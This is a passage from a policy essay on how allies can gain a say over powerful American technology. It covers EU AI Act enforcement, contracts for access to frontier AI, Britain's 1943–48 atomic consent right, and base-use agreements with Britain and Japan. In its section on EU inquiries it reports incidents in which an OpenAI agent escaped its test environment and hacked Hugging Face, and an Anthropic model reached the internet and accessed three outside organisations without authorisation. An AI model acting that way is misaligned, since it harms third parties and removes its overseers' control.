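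Under *Article 93*, the Commission can then ask a company to comply with some of the Act's duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can ask a company to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". If the company offers its own remedies during talks, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

The Commission can fine a company that refuses these measures, even though they are worded as requests in the article. Article 101 caps the fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the cap is €600 million. The €15 million figure applies only when turnover is below €500 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The EU's Court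 of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

A company that earned more than 3% of its turnover from one model in Europe might pay the fine and keep selling the model. Article 101 also refers to periodic penalty payments, which would make it more expensive to continue breaking the rules, but it doesn't set their amount.

If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, the Commission can order interim measures before opening formal proceedings. These can include keeping a model off the market, which is the closest the EU comes to stopping a release in advance. The Commission needs only a *prima facie* finding, meaning that at first sight the company appears to have broken the Act.

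### A veto over one market

Unlike Japan's consent right over Heron, EU law lets a company release a model in Europe without the Commission's approval, and the Commission has to find legal grounds to stop it. The Commission could not block Heron merely to win two months of early access for European utilities, whereas Japan could use an unconditional veto to bargain for such access for its own.

The EU's power has one advantage over a right granted by the US government, because the US government cannot revoke it. The White House could interrupt British testing with a request to two companies, but only EU legislators can repeal Article 93. The United States can still press those legislators to repeal it, or press the Commission not to use its powers.

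The Commission's power covers only the EU market. If it had Heron withdrawn, a factory in Stuttgart could no longer buy the model to repair its control systems, while a criminal in another country could still use it to attack them. Banning such a model could deprive Europeans of its benefits while leaving them exposed to most of the danger. A ban would work much better against a system that mainly harms its own users, such as a manipulative chatbot, because keeping it out of Europe would also keep out most of the harm.

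European decisions can still affect the rest of the world if a company would rather change a model everywhere than maintain a separate European version or lose its European customers. Lawyers call this the "Brussels effect", and Slaughter and May say it is an open question whether the AI Act will have this effect. It is most likely when the EU requires an inexpensive change, such as a better filter, and least likely when it demands that a company abandon a profitable model.

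The Commission also cannot make a company sell a model in Europe, so its powers would not have restored access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Banning other American models in retaliation would have cut European hospitals and firms off from even more of the tools they used.

American and European orders could also conflict. The Commission can demand the weights of a model on the EU market, while an American order like the one in June could make it a crime to give them to European evaluators. A company facing both orders could avoid the conflict by leaving the European market. RUSI notes that AI companies are already reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator.

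### Whether the Act reaches use inside the company

Pistillo (2025) treats it as an open question whether the EU AI Act applies to a company's internal use of its models, and sets out the arguments on both sides in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from Apollo Research.

The argument that the Act covers internal use starts with its definitions. The Act applies to companies that put an AI system into service in the EU, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". An American company whose engineers in Dublin use an unreleased system would seem to be covered. The Act can also apply when people in the EU use a system's output, even if the system runs elsewhere.

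These provisions concern AI systems, while the Act covers general-purpose models only once a company places them on the market. But under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a model counts as placed on the market if a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service. Pistillo points out that a model needs tools, permissions and other supporting software to do much useful work inside a company, so most models in serious internal use would already be part of a system.

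But the same recital exempts models used only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. It adds, in the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. That last sentence would probably cover the models that matter most for deployment decisions, but a recital can only help to interpret the law's binding articles.

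A separate exemption covers systems and models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. A company might argue that this includes an AI system working on its successor. Pistillo thinks the exemption is narrower, because the Act distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at a product. He draws on EU chemicals law, which makes a similar distinction. It defines scientific research as controlled experiments with less than one tonne of a substance a year, and it counts scaling up a production process in a pilot plant as product development. A thousand copies of Heron designing the company's next commercial model would look more like product development.

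Location may be the harder problem for the EU. If American staff use a system in an American data centre and none of its output reaches Europe, it is difficult to call this "own use in the Union". Once a model is covered, however, its provider must assess and reduce systemic risks over the model's whole life, including development before release. The Commission might therefore be able to penalise a company later for carelessness before release, but by then the internal use would be over.

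### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 are testing the Act's reach. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. During separate tests, an Anthropic model reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal information requests in October, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, but did not name them. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring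 of how people use the models. On 9 October the Commission also convened its scientific panel for a special meeting on incidents in which companies had lost control of models.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or delay them until January. The Commission had not opened them as of 6 December. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

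The companies' best defence is probably that both incidents happened during testing. Legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers this, and even Pistillo, who reads the research exemption narrowly, accepts that testing before internal deployment arguably falls outside the Act. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That argument would be stronger if the companies already sold the models in Europe or later released them there. The Commission has also asked whether the agents breached any organisations based in the EU.

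Washington's June order gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw two models, whereas about five months after OpenAI disclosed its breach, the Commission was still reading answers. Some of this difference in speed arises because the Commission's enforcement powers began only in August and because companies have a right to be heard. The interim procedure could be much quicker, but the Commission would first have to decide that a company had apparently broken the Act, which is the point in dispute.

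### Trading computing capacity for access

Countries without a large market or a leading testing institute might secure access to frontier AI by contract. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht argues that middle powers (countries with substantial economies, other than the United States and China) cannot realistically build the most capable models. They lack the capital, chips, energy and talent, and the leaders' spending keeps raising the amount they would need. Leicht wants them to import frontier AI under long-term agreements between governments and developers, which would supply models directly to the government and set guarantees for private companies that buy access.

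Ordinary subscriptions offer little protection, because developers often change their prices and the models they sell. Leicht urges middle powers to use whatever the AI industry needs from them as leverage. For example, a country with spare electricity could host data centres for an American developer in return for access parity, a promise that its customers would get each new model on the same date and terms as customers in the United States.

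Leicht separates three risks for an importing country. The mildest is that a supplier raises prices or offers a weaker model, which the country can guard against by keeping its software and data centres compatible with several suppliers. The second is that a supplier rations access when computing power is scarce, perhaps to train its next model or serve customers in its own country. Countries can't stockpile AI services as they can oil, so Leicht recommends buying from suppliers in several places and having some domestic computing capacity. The most serious risk is a complete cut-off, which Leicht thinks no country can rule out at an acceptable cost.

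Access parity would help allies most when access is rationed. A parity clause would have made no difference on the first night of the June order, when Americans lost access too, but the all-American list two weeks later would have breached it. Allies had this protection by accident until that list appeared, and a clause would put it in writing.

But the clause would bind the developer, which has to obey American law. A contract with Japan would be no defence if the Commerce Department threatened criminal penalties for serving Japanese customers, and commercial contracts often excuse a party from performing when a government forbids it. RUSI notes that Microsoft has publicly promised European customers that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its services there. A lawsuit might eventually succeed, but customers could be without the service until then unless a judge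 quickly suspended the order.

A country could ask the US government to sign as well and promise not to apply export controls that treat the country's customers worse than Americans. Washington could still impose such controls, but it would then be breaking its own commitment to an ally, and it had made no such commitment in June. Leicht already wants the American government to endorse such deals, partly because allies who trust their supply will buy more American technology. He also expects a cut-off to damage the exporter's credibility for a long time. Macron's warning at Evian about buying American AI suggests that this damage is real, although it did not prevent the order.

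The data centres themselves provide a stronger guarantee if the developer depends on them. Suppose Norway hosted a tenth of an American company's computing capacity, including servers for American customers. If the US government ordered the company to cut off Norwegian users, Norway could threaten to restrict the data centres' power supply, which would hurt Americans too. Host governments have similar leverage over foreign military bases. Norway would still struggle to run the model without the company's cooperation. The threat would also deter other investors, and it would weaken as the company built more capacity elsewhere.

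Parity alone is benefit-sharing in Justen's sense, because it gives a country no say over whether a model is safe enough to release or how American forces use it. The deal becomes power-sharing only to the extent that the host can use its data centres to influence those decisions.

### Building an alternative

Some allies responded to American restrictions by planning to rely less on the United States. RUSI describes a European package that includes support for home-grown open-source tools and a proposed law to expand cloud and AI infrastructure. In Britain, a group including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK announced that it would help design the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". Other governments can build on models whose weights are free to download, as Singapore's national programme does with Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

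Leicht is sceptical of national champions that promise to catch up with the leading American developers. These companies can absorb years of funding before anyone admits that they have failed, and governments may push hospitals and businesses towards their weaker products to keep them in business. A German manufacturer pushed into using a worse model would be at a disadvantage every day for the sake of protection against a cut-off that might never come.

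He sees more value in a modest fallback. European countries could jointly support a developer such as France's Mistral, whose models would keep essential services running during a cut-off. They could also move their most sensitive work to secure data centres at home. These steps would not give them any right over American deployment decisions, but they would make a cut-off less damaging. A government that can manage for a few months without American models can hold out for better terms of access.

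## Britain's right of consent over the atomic bomb, 1943 to 1948

Britain once had a veto over American use of the atomic bomb, a power no ally has over American AI. At Quebec in August 1943, President Franklin Roosevelt and Prime Minister Winston Churchill agreed in writing that neither country would use the weapon against anyone else without the other's consent. Britain used this right once, in July 1945, to approve the bombing of Japan, and gave it up in January 1948.

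### The terms agreed at Quebec

Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943) reproduces the full text of the agreement between Roosevelt and Churchill. They promised that their countries would never use the bomb against each other, would not use it against third parties "without each other's consent", and would not give third parties any information about it except by mutual consent. Under a fourth clause, the President would set the terms on which Britain shared in any industrial or commercial advantages after the war, and Churchill disclaimed any interest beyond what the President considered fair.

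The consent clause formally bound both countries equally, but in practice it restricted only the Americans, because the large plants were being built in the United States. The commercial clause openly favoured the United States, giving Washington the final decision on how far Britain could profit from nuclear energy in peacetime.

Britain could offer its atomic scientists in return. Churchill had approved a British bomb project in August 1941, before the United States entered the war, although the Manhattan Project soon overtook it. According to the agreement's preamble, pooling British and American scientists would produce a bomb sooner, and building large plants on both sides of the Atlantic would waste resources. The United States therefore paid most of the cost. Clement Attlee, who succeeded Churchill as prime minister, later argued that Britain had voluntarily given up its atomic work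 at home and deserved American help in restarting it.

The British also wanted a veto to protect themselves. According to *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of Defense (Forrestal)*, Robert Lovett, the American under secretary of state, told two senators in November 1947 that Britain had feared reprisals if the United States used the bomb in Europe. An ally that expected to suffer retaliation for an American cyberattack would have a similar reason to want a say in how American forces use AI.

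Churchill may have cared more about the partnership than about the bomb. *Britain and Hiroshima* (Hymans 2009) argues that Churchill saw joint atomic work as a step towards a permanent union of Britain and the United States, perhaps with a common citizenship. That would help explain why he accepted the commercial clause so readily. In May 1944 he wrote of the Americans that he had "no fear that they will maltreat us or cheat us".

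### The Combined Policy Committee and the Hyde Park memorandum

The agreement set up a Combined Policy Committee in Washington, with three American members, two British and one Canadian. The American members were Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, and two leading science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant. The committee agreed the programme of work in the two countries, allocated scarce materials and equipment, and settled disputes over what the agreement meant. The governments kept control of the committee, which had no voting rule.

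In the Quebec Agreement, Roosevelt and Churchill did not specify how one government should ask for the other's consent, how much notice it should give, or what the other was entitled to know before answering.

The rules on information were more detailed. Committee members and their immediate technical advisers could exchange everything, and scientists could exchange information fully with colleagues working on the same part of the project. But the two sides would share information on the design, construction and operation of large plants only when the committee approved it, case by case. Britain therefore had the weakest claim to this information, which it would need most if it wanted to make its own bombs after the war.

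In June 1944 the partners also set up the Combined Development Trust, a joint agency that tried to buy up the world's uranium and thorium. Uranium later gave Britain more bargaining power than the veto did.

Roosevelt and Churchill signed a second document at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, in September 1944. They wrote that the bomb "might perhaps, after mature consideration, be used against the Japanese". They also agreed that full military and commercial collaboration should continue after Japan's defeat unless both governments decided to end it. They rejected a proposal to tell the world about the bomb as a step toward international control.

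That proposal had come from inside Churchill's government. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British project, feared an arms race with the Soviet Union and wanted to discuss control of the bomb before anyone used it. He and his colleagues coached the Danish physicist Niels Bohr to make the case to Churchill and then to Roosevelt. Churchill met Bohr and Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, in May 1944. Bohr said that Churchill "scolded us like two schoolboys".

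The Hyde Park memorandum promised Britain a great deal, but it was a private paper between Roosevelt and Churchill. After Roosevelt died in April 1945, British officials learned through a back channel that he had told nobody about it. They also learned that the Quebec Agreement did not bind his successor, Harry Truman, according to Ruane in *Winston Churchill, the atomic bomb and the end of the war*.

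### How Britain gave its consent

On 30 April 1945 Field Marshal Sir Henry Maitland Wilson, a British member of the committee, warned London that the Americans would soon need to know Britain's views on using the bomb. Anderson asked Churchill for comments on 2 May. Churchill took nearly three weeks to send a short reply, then kept Anderson's draft instructions for Wilson almost a month before returning them with minor changes. He approved the final request on 1 July by Hymans's account, or 2 July by Ruane's. By then the Americans had chosen the first target on their own.

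The committee met at the Pentagon on 4 July. Wilson said that the British government agreed to the use of the weapon against Japan, and added that Churchill might wish to discuss the matter with Truman at their coming meeting near Berlin. According to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945), the committee then "took note" that the two governments had agreed.

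The recorded consent named no city, date or number of bombs. Hymans reads it as blanket approval for Hiroshima, Nagasaki and any further Japanese targets the Americans might have wanted. Britain gave this consent 12 days before the first test explosion. If Japan approved every American operation using Heron against a particular country before the developer had finished testing the model, it would be doing much the same.

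### Whether Britain could have refused

Britain consented to the use of the bomb almost two weeks before the Potsdam conference opened, though Churchill told Parliament in August 1945 that he and Truman had taken the decision at Potsdam. In Truman's account, quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Editor's Note*, the final decision on where and when to use the bomb "was up to me". Ruane regards the American request for consent as a diplomatic courtesy.

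The British official historians John Ehrman and Margaret Gowing thought that Britain was too weak to do more than approve what the Americans wanted. They also noted that British officials hoped an easy agreement would encourage Washington to continue atomic cooperation after the war. The American historians Martin Sherwin and Barton Bernstein argued instead that Britain approved because Churchill wanted the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet Union.

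Hymans rejects both explanations and thinks that Churchill did not understand how important the weapon was until he read the full test report on 22 July. On 18 July Churchill pressed Truman to soften the demand for Japan's unconditional surrender, which he would hardly have done if he had thought Britain powerless in the Pacific. He also left the paperwork on his desk for weeks, so Hymans doubts that he was excited by the bomb's power over Moscow. The evidence for Churchill's private reasoning is thin, as Hymans concedes, but the slow replies are hard to reconcile with the idea that he was eager to use the bomb against Stalin.

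Others in the British government had doubts. Gowing found that Anderson was deeply concerned about using the bomb. Lord Halifax, the ambassador in Washington, went to Stimson on his own initiative and suggested giving the Japanese at least 48 hours' warning. Cherwell told Churchill in March 1945 that he expected the Americans to propose a way to avoid an arms race before they used the weapon. Britain made none of these points a condition of its consent.

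Churchill made sure that few people in the British government knew enough about the bomb to raise objections. In March 1944 Anderson asked to inform the War Cabinet, the service ministers and the chiefs of staff. Churchill refused, and wrote "What can they do about it?" in the margin of one of these requests. Cherwell later told him, in a letter quoted in the British Academy's *The Nuclear Certificate*, that the question had apparently never come before the Cabinet or its Defence Committee. Attlee, who took office eleven days before Hiroshima, said he had known "absolutely nothing" about the weapon.

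Even a united British government could probably not have stopped the bombing. Hymans finds it hard to imagine a British veto succeeding if the Americans were strongly determined to go ahead. The Americans had the bombs and the aircraft, and Britain had no physical way to prevent a mission.

Conditional consent was a more realistic option. Britain could have agreed on condition that Japan received a warning, or an assurance that its emperor could stay. Churchill made a similar request on 18 July, when he asked Truman to let the Japanese save some of their military honour. But he had consented two weeks earlier, so he could no longer make this a condition. Truman replied that the Japanese had no military honour left after Pearl Harbor, so he might have rejected an earlier request too. Hymans thinks that Britain's best opportunity was in 1944, while American thinking was still unsettled, and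 that Churchill wasted it by silencing Anderson and Bohr.

### How the right ended

The secrecy that protected the project during the war left the agreement with few defenders afterwards. In 1946, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act, which severely restricted what the United States could tell any foreign government. Congress did not know that Roosevelt had promised Britain a veto and an exchange of information. It learned of the agreement only in 1947, according to the International Churchill Society (2013).

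The National Security Archive's *Consultation is Presidential Business* (2005) says this Act ended the consent arrangement by preventing the President from sharing responsibility for decisions on nuclear use. The Act certainly made the promise harder to honour. But American officials still thought they had to negotiate the clause away at the end of 1947, which suggests they did not believe the Act had already ended Britain's right of consent.

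Technical cooperation was already breaking down when Congress acted. In November 1945 Truman, Attlee and the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, had signed a statement calling for "full and effective cooperation". Britain then decided to build reactors to make plutonium and asked for American help. American officials worried about putting such plants in a country so exposed to attack. Truman told Attlee that "full and effective cooperation" covered only basic science, and that nobody had told him it included supplying plant designs, according to Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*.

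Britain still had uranium ore that the United States badly needed. Under an interim arrangement of July 1946, the two countries split newly available ore equally. The British programme was small, so ore piled up in Britain while the American bomb programme ran short. By late 1947 the British stockpile was about 3,200 tons.

In November 1947 Lovett discussed the problem with Senators Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper, who strongly opposed the consent clause. Lovett proposed to scrap it, move most of the British uranium to North America, and limit future British supplies to what Britain could use. Vandenberg was satisfied with the plan but said that if it failed, he would propose conditions on long-term American aid to Britain, which was close to bankruptcy and counting on the Marshall Plan.

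The State Department did not want to demand uranium in exchange for aid. Lovett thought that no British government could surrender such an important asset for a sum that would barely help its finances, according to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting of the American Members* (1947). But he warned his colleagues that Congress might write uranium into the aid legislation unless they reached an agreement soon. Britain therefore had good reason to settle before Congress debated the aid, even if no American negotiator threatened to withhold it.

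When the Combined Policy Committee met on 10 December 1947, Lovett listed three main topics, which were scientific information, raw materials and a public announcement, but did not list the consent clause. Towards the end of the meeting Sir Gordon Munro, a British member, asked what would happen to the wartime agreements. Lovett replied that he tentatively favoured getting them out of the way, apart from anything still useful, according to Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1947). In 1950 he was more direct, reminding colleagues that ending British consent had been "a salient objective" of the negotiations, according to a memorandum attached to Jessup (1950), in *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large (Jessup)*.

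Donald Maclean, one of the secretaries who signed the December minutes, was a British diplomat spying for the Soviet Union. Justen's worry that sharing technology gives thieves more ways to reach it also applies to shared committees.

On 7 January 1948 the three governments adopted a *modus vivendi*, an informal interim arrangement. It declared their earlier atomic agreements "null and of no effect", with some exceptions. The National Security Council's *Staff Study Prepared by Representatives of the Special Committee* (1952) confirms that none of the exceptions concerned the use of atomic weapons. The governments recorded the arrangement as a minute of a committee meeting, so it did not need the Senate's approval.

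### What Britain received

Britain kept its seat on the committee and enough uranium for its current programme. It also gained an exchange of information in nine technical areas, within the limits of American law. The end of the Quebec Agreement also removed the President's say over Britain's commercial use of atomic energy, but Washington gave up little by this, because the negotiators had already discussed lifting those restrictions after the war.

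The United States got all the uranium from the Belgian Congo for two years, as well as 250 tons already on their way to Britain and most of Britain's idle stockpile. The British negotiators had arrived with Cabinet instructions not to ship any of it. They went home midway through the talks and returned ready to agree. Meanwhile, the Canadians had spoken in favor of the American side in London.

Lovett (1948), in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, told Congress that the exchange of information was "heavily loaded in our favor". He had reason to make the deal sound good to a sceptical committee. But Arneson, in a later account written for use inside the State Department, supports him, reporting that the Americans consistently got most of the available ore and shared less information than Britain wanted.

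### What the veto was worth

Britain's consent right was formally stronger than anything allies have asked for over AI, and it covered the project's most important decision, whether to use the bomb. But Britain could enforce it only by threatening to damage a relationship it depended on. Refusing consent would have put at risk the American atomic knowledge it wanted during the war and the American money it wanted afterwards. A government that relies on an American developer for its hospitals' software would face a similar problem if it vetoed the developer's next model.

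The clause also depended too much on two leaders. Roosevelt died before the decision to use the bomb, and Churchill kept the project from most of the people who might have helped him use the veto well. If ministers and military chiefs had known about the bomb in 1944, they could have worked out what Britain wanted in return for its consent. If Congress had approved the promise, Truman's government would have found it harder to discard, although Congress might well have rejected it.

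The case for the agreement is that it gave Britain access and standing it could not otherwise have had. British scientists worked inside the Manhattan Project, and a British scientist and a British officer flew in the observation plane at Nagasaki. British representatives heard about American plans before the President acted on them. At the 4 July meeting, for example, Stimson explained how he had advised Truman to bring up the bomb with Stalin. Hymans argues that joint control of the uranium trust preserved the Anglo-American relationship after the McMahon Act.

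Most of those benefits came from the clauses on cooperation and from the trust, and Britain might have had them without a veto. The consent clause did have some value, because Washington would not have worked so hard to remove a promise it considered meaningless. Britain seems to have given it up for little in return. In Lovett's account of the negotiations, the British resisted giving up their uranium, but he mentions no resistance to giving up the right to be asked before the United States used the bomb. When British leaders sought a say again in the 1950s, they could use the presence of American bombers on British airfields as leverage.

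## American bases in Britain and Japan

Britain gave up its right of consent over the atomic bomb in January 1948. By that spring, British and American commanders had agreed that American bombers would attack the Soviet Union from British airfields if war came. This gave Britain a new claim to be consulted, because whoever owns the weapons, a host government can refuse to let an ally fight from its soil. A right of consent based on territory covers only what the ally does from there. Britain gained such a right in 1951, and Japan appeared to gain one in 1960.

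### A spoken promise and a published one

After the Korean War began in 1950, the US Air Force sent atomic bomb casings to British bases but kept the nuclear cores at home. On 30 November Truman told a press conference that there had always been "active consideration" of using the bomb in Korea, and Attlee flew to Washington the following week. According to the National Security Archive, Truman promised not to use the bomb without consulting London unless the United States was under attack. Attlee asked for this in writing, but Truman refused, saying that writing a man's word down did not make it any better. The public statement committed him only to keeping Britain "informed". His advisers then tried to withdraw even the spoken promise, but the British would not change their record of it. In 1953 Anthony Eden, the foreign secretary, asked Eisenhower to renew the promise, and Eisenhower declined.

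Britain got more of a say over the bases, because the Americans needed them. Attlee reached an understanding with Truman in October 1951, the month Churchill replaced him as prime minister. A defence minister told Parliament in 1981 that no formal document had recorded the understanding (Hansard, *United States Forces*). Churchill and Truman published the terms on 9 January 1952. Their communiqué reaffirmed that the two governments would decide jointly on any emergency use of the bases, "in the light of the circumstances prevailing at the time" (Truman Library, 1952).

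A joint decision needs both parties to agree, so this looks like a right of consent. Some American officials privately read such arrangements that way. In June 1952 a National Security Council staff study, which quoted the communiqué, advised the President to consider consulting other governments before using atomic weapons, especially governments "whose consent is required" for strikes from their bases.

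But the phrase about circumstances would have let an American president decide that there was no time for a joint decision if Soviet bombers were already on their way. The National Security Archive calls the phrase an "escape clause" and notes that Washington never accepted a veto over rapid retaliation, even retaliation by forces stationed in Britain.

*US Forces in the UK*, a House of Commons Library briefing, points out that Truman and Churchill also did not define an "emergency" (Brooke-Holland 2015). British governments have since interpreted the understanding to cover any operational use of the bases, including combat missions by American aircraft. But in 1957, when an MP asked which part of the understanding regulated putting American bombers in Britain on fifteen-minute alert, Macmillan told Parliament that it did not cover the readiness of American forces (Hansard 1957). Such an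 alert could alarm the Soviet government and make war more likely, but the understanding gave the British government no say over it.

Another MP had asked in December 1951 whether Britain could have the American forces withdrawn if the United States entered a war that Britain wanted to avoid. Churchill answered only that using the bases in an emergency would be a matter for joint decision, according to Hansard (1951). Britain could therefore object to a mission, but the understanding gave it no stated right to remove the bombers.

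### How the two leaders would decide

By 1958 the Soviet launch of Sputnik had made a surprise missile attack easier to imagine. The British public was also worried about American aircraft carrying nuclear weapons over the country. Jones (2024), in *A matter of joint decision*, finds that Parliament pressed the government to agree consultation procedures with the Americans. Macmillan wrote to Eisenhower in April, and by 7 June two officials, Robert Murphy and Sir Patrick Dean, had produced a plan.

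Under the Murphy-Dean procedures, the president and the prime minister would speak personally before committing American bombers in Britain to a nuclear attack. The procedures survive, with deletions, in the US and UK governments' *Report to the President and the Prime Minister* (1958). How much time the leaders had depended on the kind of warning. Strategic warning meant early intelligence that an enemy intended to attack, which would leave time to prepare forces. Tactical warning meant clear evidence, from radar for example, that an attack was imminent or under way.

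On tactical warning of an attack, the American commander could launch his alert bombers immediately. They would fly towards their targets along prearranged routes but could not cross a specified line without further orders. This protected the bombers from destruction on the ground and gave the leaders a little time to talk. The Americans could reverse the launch but not an order to cross the line, and Murphy and Dean required a joint decision only for that order.

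The procedures did not apply to American forces outside Britain, and the United States kept the right to withdraw its air units from Britain and send them elsewhere. A president who expected Britain to refuse could therefore move the bombers first.

Macmillan faced the same limit in 1960, when Britain agreed to host American submarines carrying nuclear missiles at Holy Loch in Scotland. He proposed that any launch within 100 miles of Britain require a joint decision. Eisenhower promised not to launch from British territorial waters without Britain's consent, but beyond them he offered only to take "every possible step" to consult. The United States could therefore avoid Britain's veto by moving a submarine farther out to sea.

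The British corrected one weakness of the wartime agreements, which had depended on Roosevelt personally. Before Kennedy took office, they arranged for officials to brief him on the understandings, and he confirmed them in writing in February 1961. Johnson did the same in 1964. Each new president received a short paper listing what his predecessors had promised, so prime ministers did not have to rely on a private document that the new administration had never seen.

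### Libya in 1986 and Iran in 2026

In April 1986 Margaret Thatcher allowed American F-111 bombers to attack Libya from bases in England. She told Parliament that she had agreed to strikes on specific targets involved in terrorism, a much narrower consent than Britain gave in 1945 for using the atomic bomb against Japan. France and Spain refused to let the bombers cross their airspace, so the crews flew around both countries to attack. Aircraft from American carriers struck other targets.

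Forty years later, Starmer refused a request to use RAF Fairford in Gloucestershire and Diego Garcia, a British island territory in the Indian Ocean, for a pre-emptive strike on Iran, according to British press reports cited by Lendon for CNN. He reportedly thought that it could break international law. The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February 2026 without the British bases. The United Nations definition of aggression includes letting another state use one's territory for an act of aggression, so a host has its own legal reasons for wanting a say in how its bases are used.

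Iran then fired missiles and drones at countries across the Gulf, and the United States made a second, narrower request, which Starmer accepted on 1 March. He told Parliament in his *Prime Minister's Oral Statement on Iran* (2026) that American forces could use the bases to destroy Iranian missiles in their depots or at their launchers, but not to join the wider offensive.

The attorney general further limited the permission to missile facilities that Iran used against countries not previously involved in the conflict. Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases* (2026) doubts that anyone could reliably sort Iranian launchers this way, since some had presumably fired at both Israel and the Gulf states. It also doubts that American pilots would readily accept a rule against hitting weapons that threatened only their own forces.

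Britain has not explained how it checks compliance. When Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked how Starmer could be sure that defensive missions would not become offensive, Starmer replied that he had agreed to defensive use of the bases, according to Hansard (2026). Al Carns, a defence minister, would not confirm whether London approved individual targets and refused to publish a list of strikes, citing operational security, as Langford reports in *UK confirms limits on US strikes launched from British bases*. Britain may check targets secretly, but an American officer, usually a colonel, commands each American base. The Royal Air Force officer at the main sites is normally two ranks lower and acts as a liaison.

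On 20 March the British government extended its permission to cover missile sites that Iran was using to attack ships in the Strait of Hormuz, according to the House of Commons Library's *Lebanon and the end of UN Interim Force in Lebanon's mandate*. Starmer's successor, Andy Burnham, continued the policy in July. Chatham House's *Starmer's handling of Trump and Iran reflects public opinion* (2026) describes the British position as a series of gradual concessions.

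Britain kept some limits on American use of its bases. TRT World's *UK denies US use of British bases for attacks on Iran infrastructure* reported that in April the government was ready to refuse any request to bomb Iranian bridges and power plants from them, although Washington had not yet made one. Christoph Bergs, an airpower researcher quoted in RUSI's *UK confirms US military now using British bases for operations against Iran* (2026), expected that restricting the bases to defensive operations would keep the number of missions from Britain modest. Britain's right to refuse therefore probably affected which missions flew from its territory, but it did not prevent the war.

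A host that allows a mission also risks retaliation, even if it had no part in choosing the target. In July Iran's Revolutionary Guards said that American aircraft had bombed Iran from Fairford and that any base used for such attacks was a legitimate target, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Armed forces ready to defend country after Iran threatens bases, UK says*.

The Americans could also leave, and once their bombers had gone, Britain had no say over where they flew next. By 4 October the United States had flown all its bombers home from Fairford, about a week after British police arrested several men over a suspected plot to attack the base. Secretary of State Marco Rubio would not directly link the two events and called the movements routine, according to Xinhua's *British gov't says RAF Fairford base safe after U.S. withdraws bombers* (2026).

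The United States can even gain influence over the host's territory. Britain had agreed to transfer the Chagos Islands, which include Diego Garcia, to Mauritius. After Trump attacked the deal in September 2026, the defence secretary, Wes Streeting, said that Britain "can't go ahead without American support" (Melley, *What to know about the deal by Britain to surrender the Chagos Islands*, 2026).

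### Japan's right to prior consultation

The 1951 security treaty between the United States and Japan let American forces use their bases in Japan without asking the Japanese government. Prime Minister Nobusuke Kishi negotiated a new treaty, and on 19 January 1960 he and Secretary of State Christian Herter exchanged notes that required "prior consultation" in three cases:

- a major change in the deployment of American forces into Japan
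- a major change in their equipment
- the use of bases in Japan for combat operations launched from there, other than to defend Japan itself

Japanese governments later explained that a major deployment meant roughly an army division, or its air or naval equivalent. They said a major change in equipment meant bringing in nuclear warheads or longer-range missiles, or building bases for them.

Consultation would ordinarily give Japan only a right to be heard. But in a joint communiqué issued the same day, Eisenhower assured Kishi that the United States had no intention of acting against Japan's wishes on these matters. Japanese ministers told parliament that they could therefore say no. On paper, the Japanese arrangement was more specific than the British understanding, because Kishi and Herter had listed what would require consultation and made no exception for the circumstances of the moment.

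The United States is not known to have ever formally invoked the consultation procedure. During the Vietnam War, American ships and troops regularly left Japan for the fighting. The Japanese government treated these departures as transfers to another area, not as combat operations launched from Japan, so they needed no consultation. A ship could load ammunition at a Japanese port and receive combat orders at sea.

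### The secret understandings

On 6 January 1960, Foreign Minister Aiichiro Fujiyama and the American ambassador, Douglas MacArthur II, initialled a confidential record that supported this interpretation. They agreed that moving units out of Japan would not require consultation, and that the new right would not affect existing procedures for American warships entering Japanese ports. Some of those ships carried nuclear weapons, and Washington concluded that they could keep bringing them into port without consulting Japan.

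Japanese ministers told the public the opposite, that the United States would have to consult Japan before bringing in any nuclear weapons, even on ships visiting its ports. In 1963 the American ambassador, Edwin Reischauer, explained the American interpretation to Foreign Minister Masayoshi Ohira, who did not contest it. Later Japanese governments still assured parliament that no nuclear weapons could have entered, because the United States had never asked to consult. But under the American interpretation, it did not have to ask about port visits.

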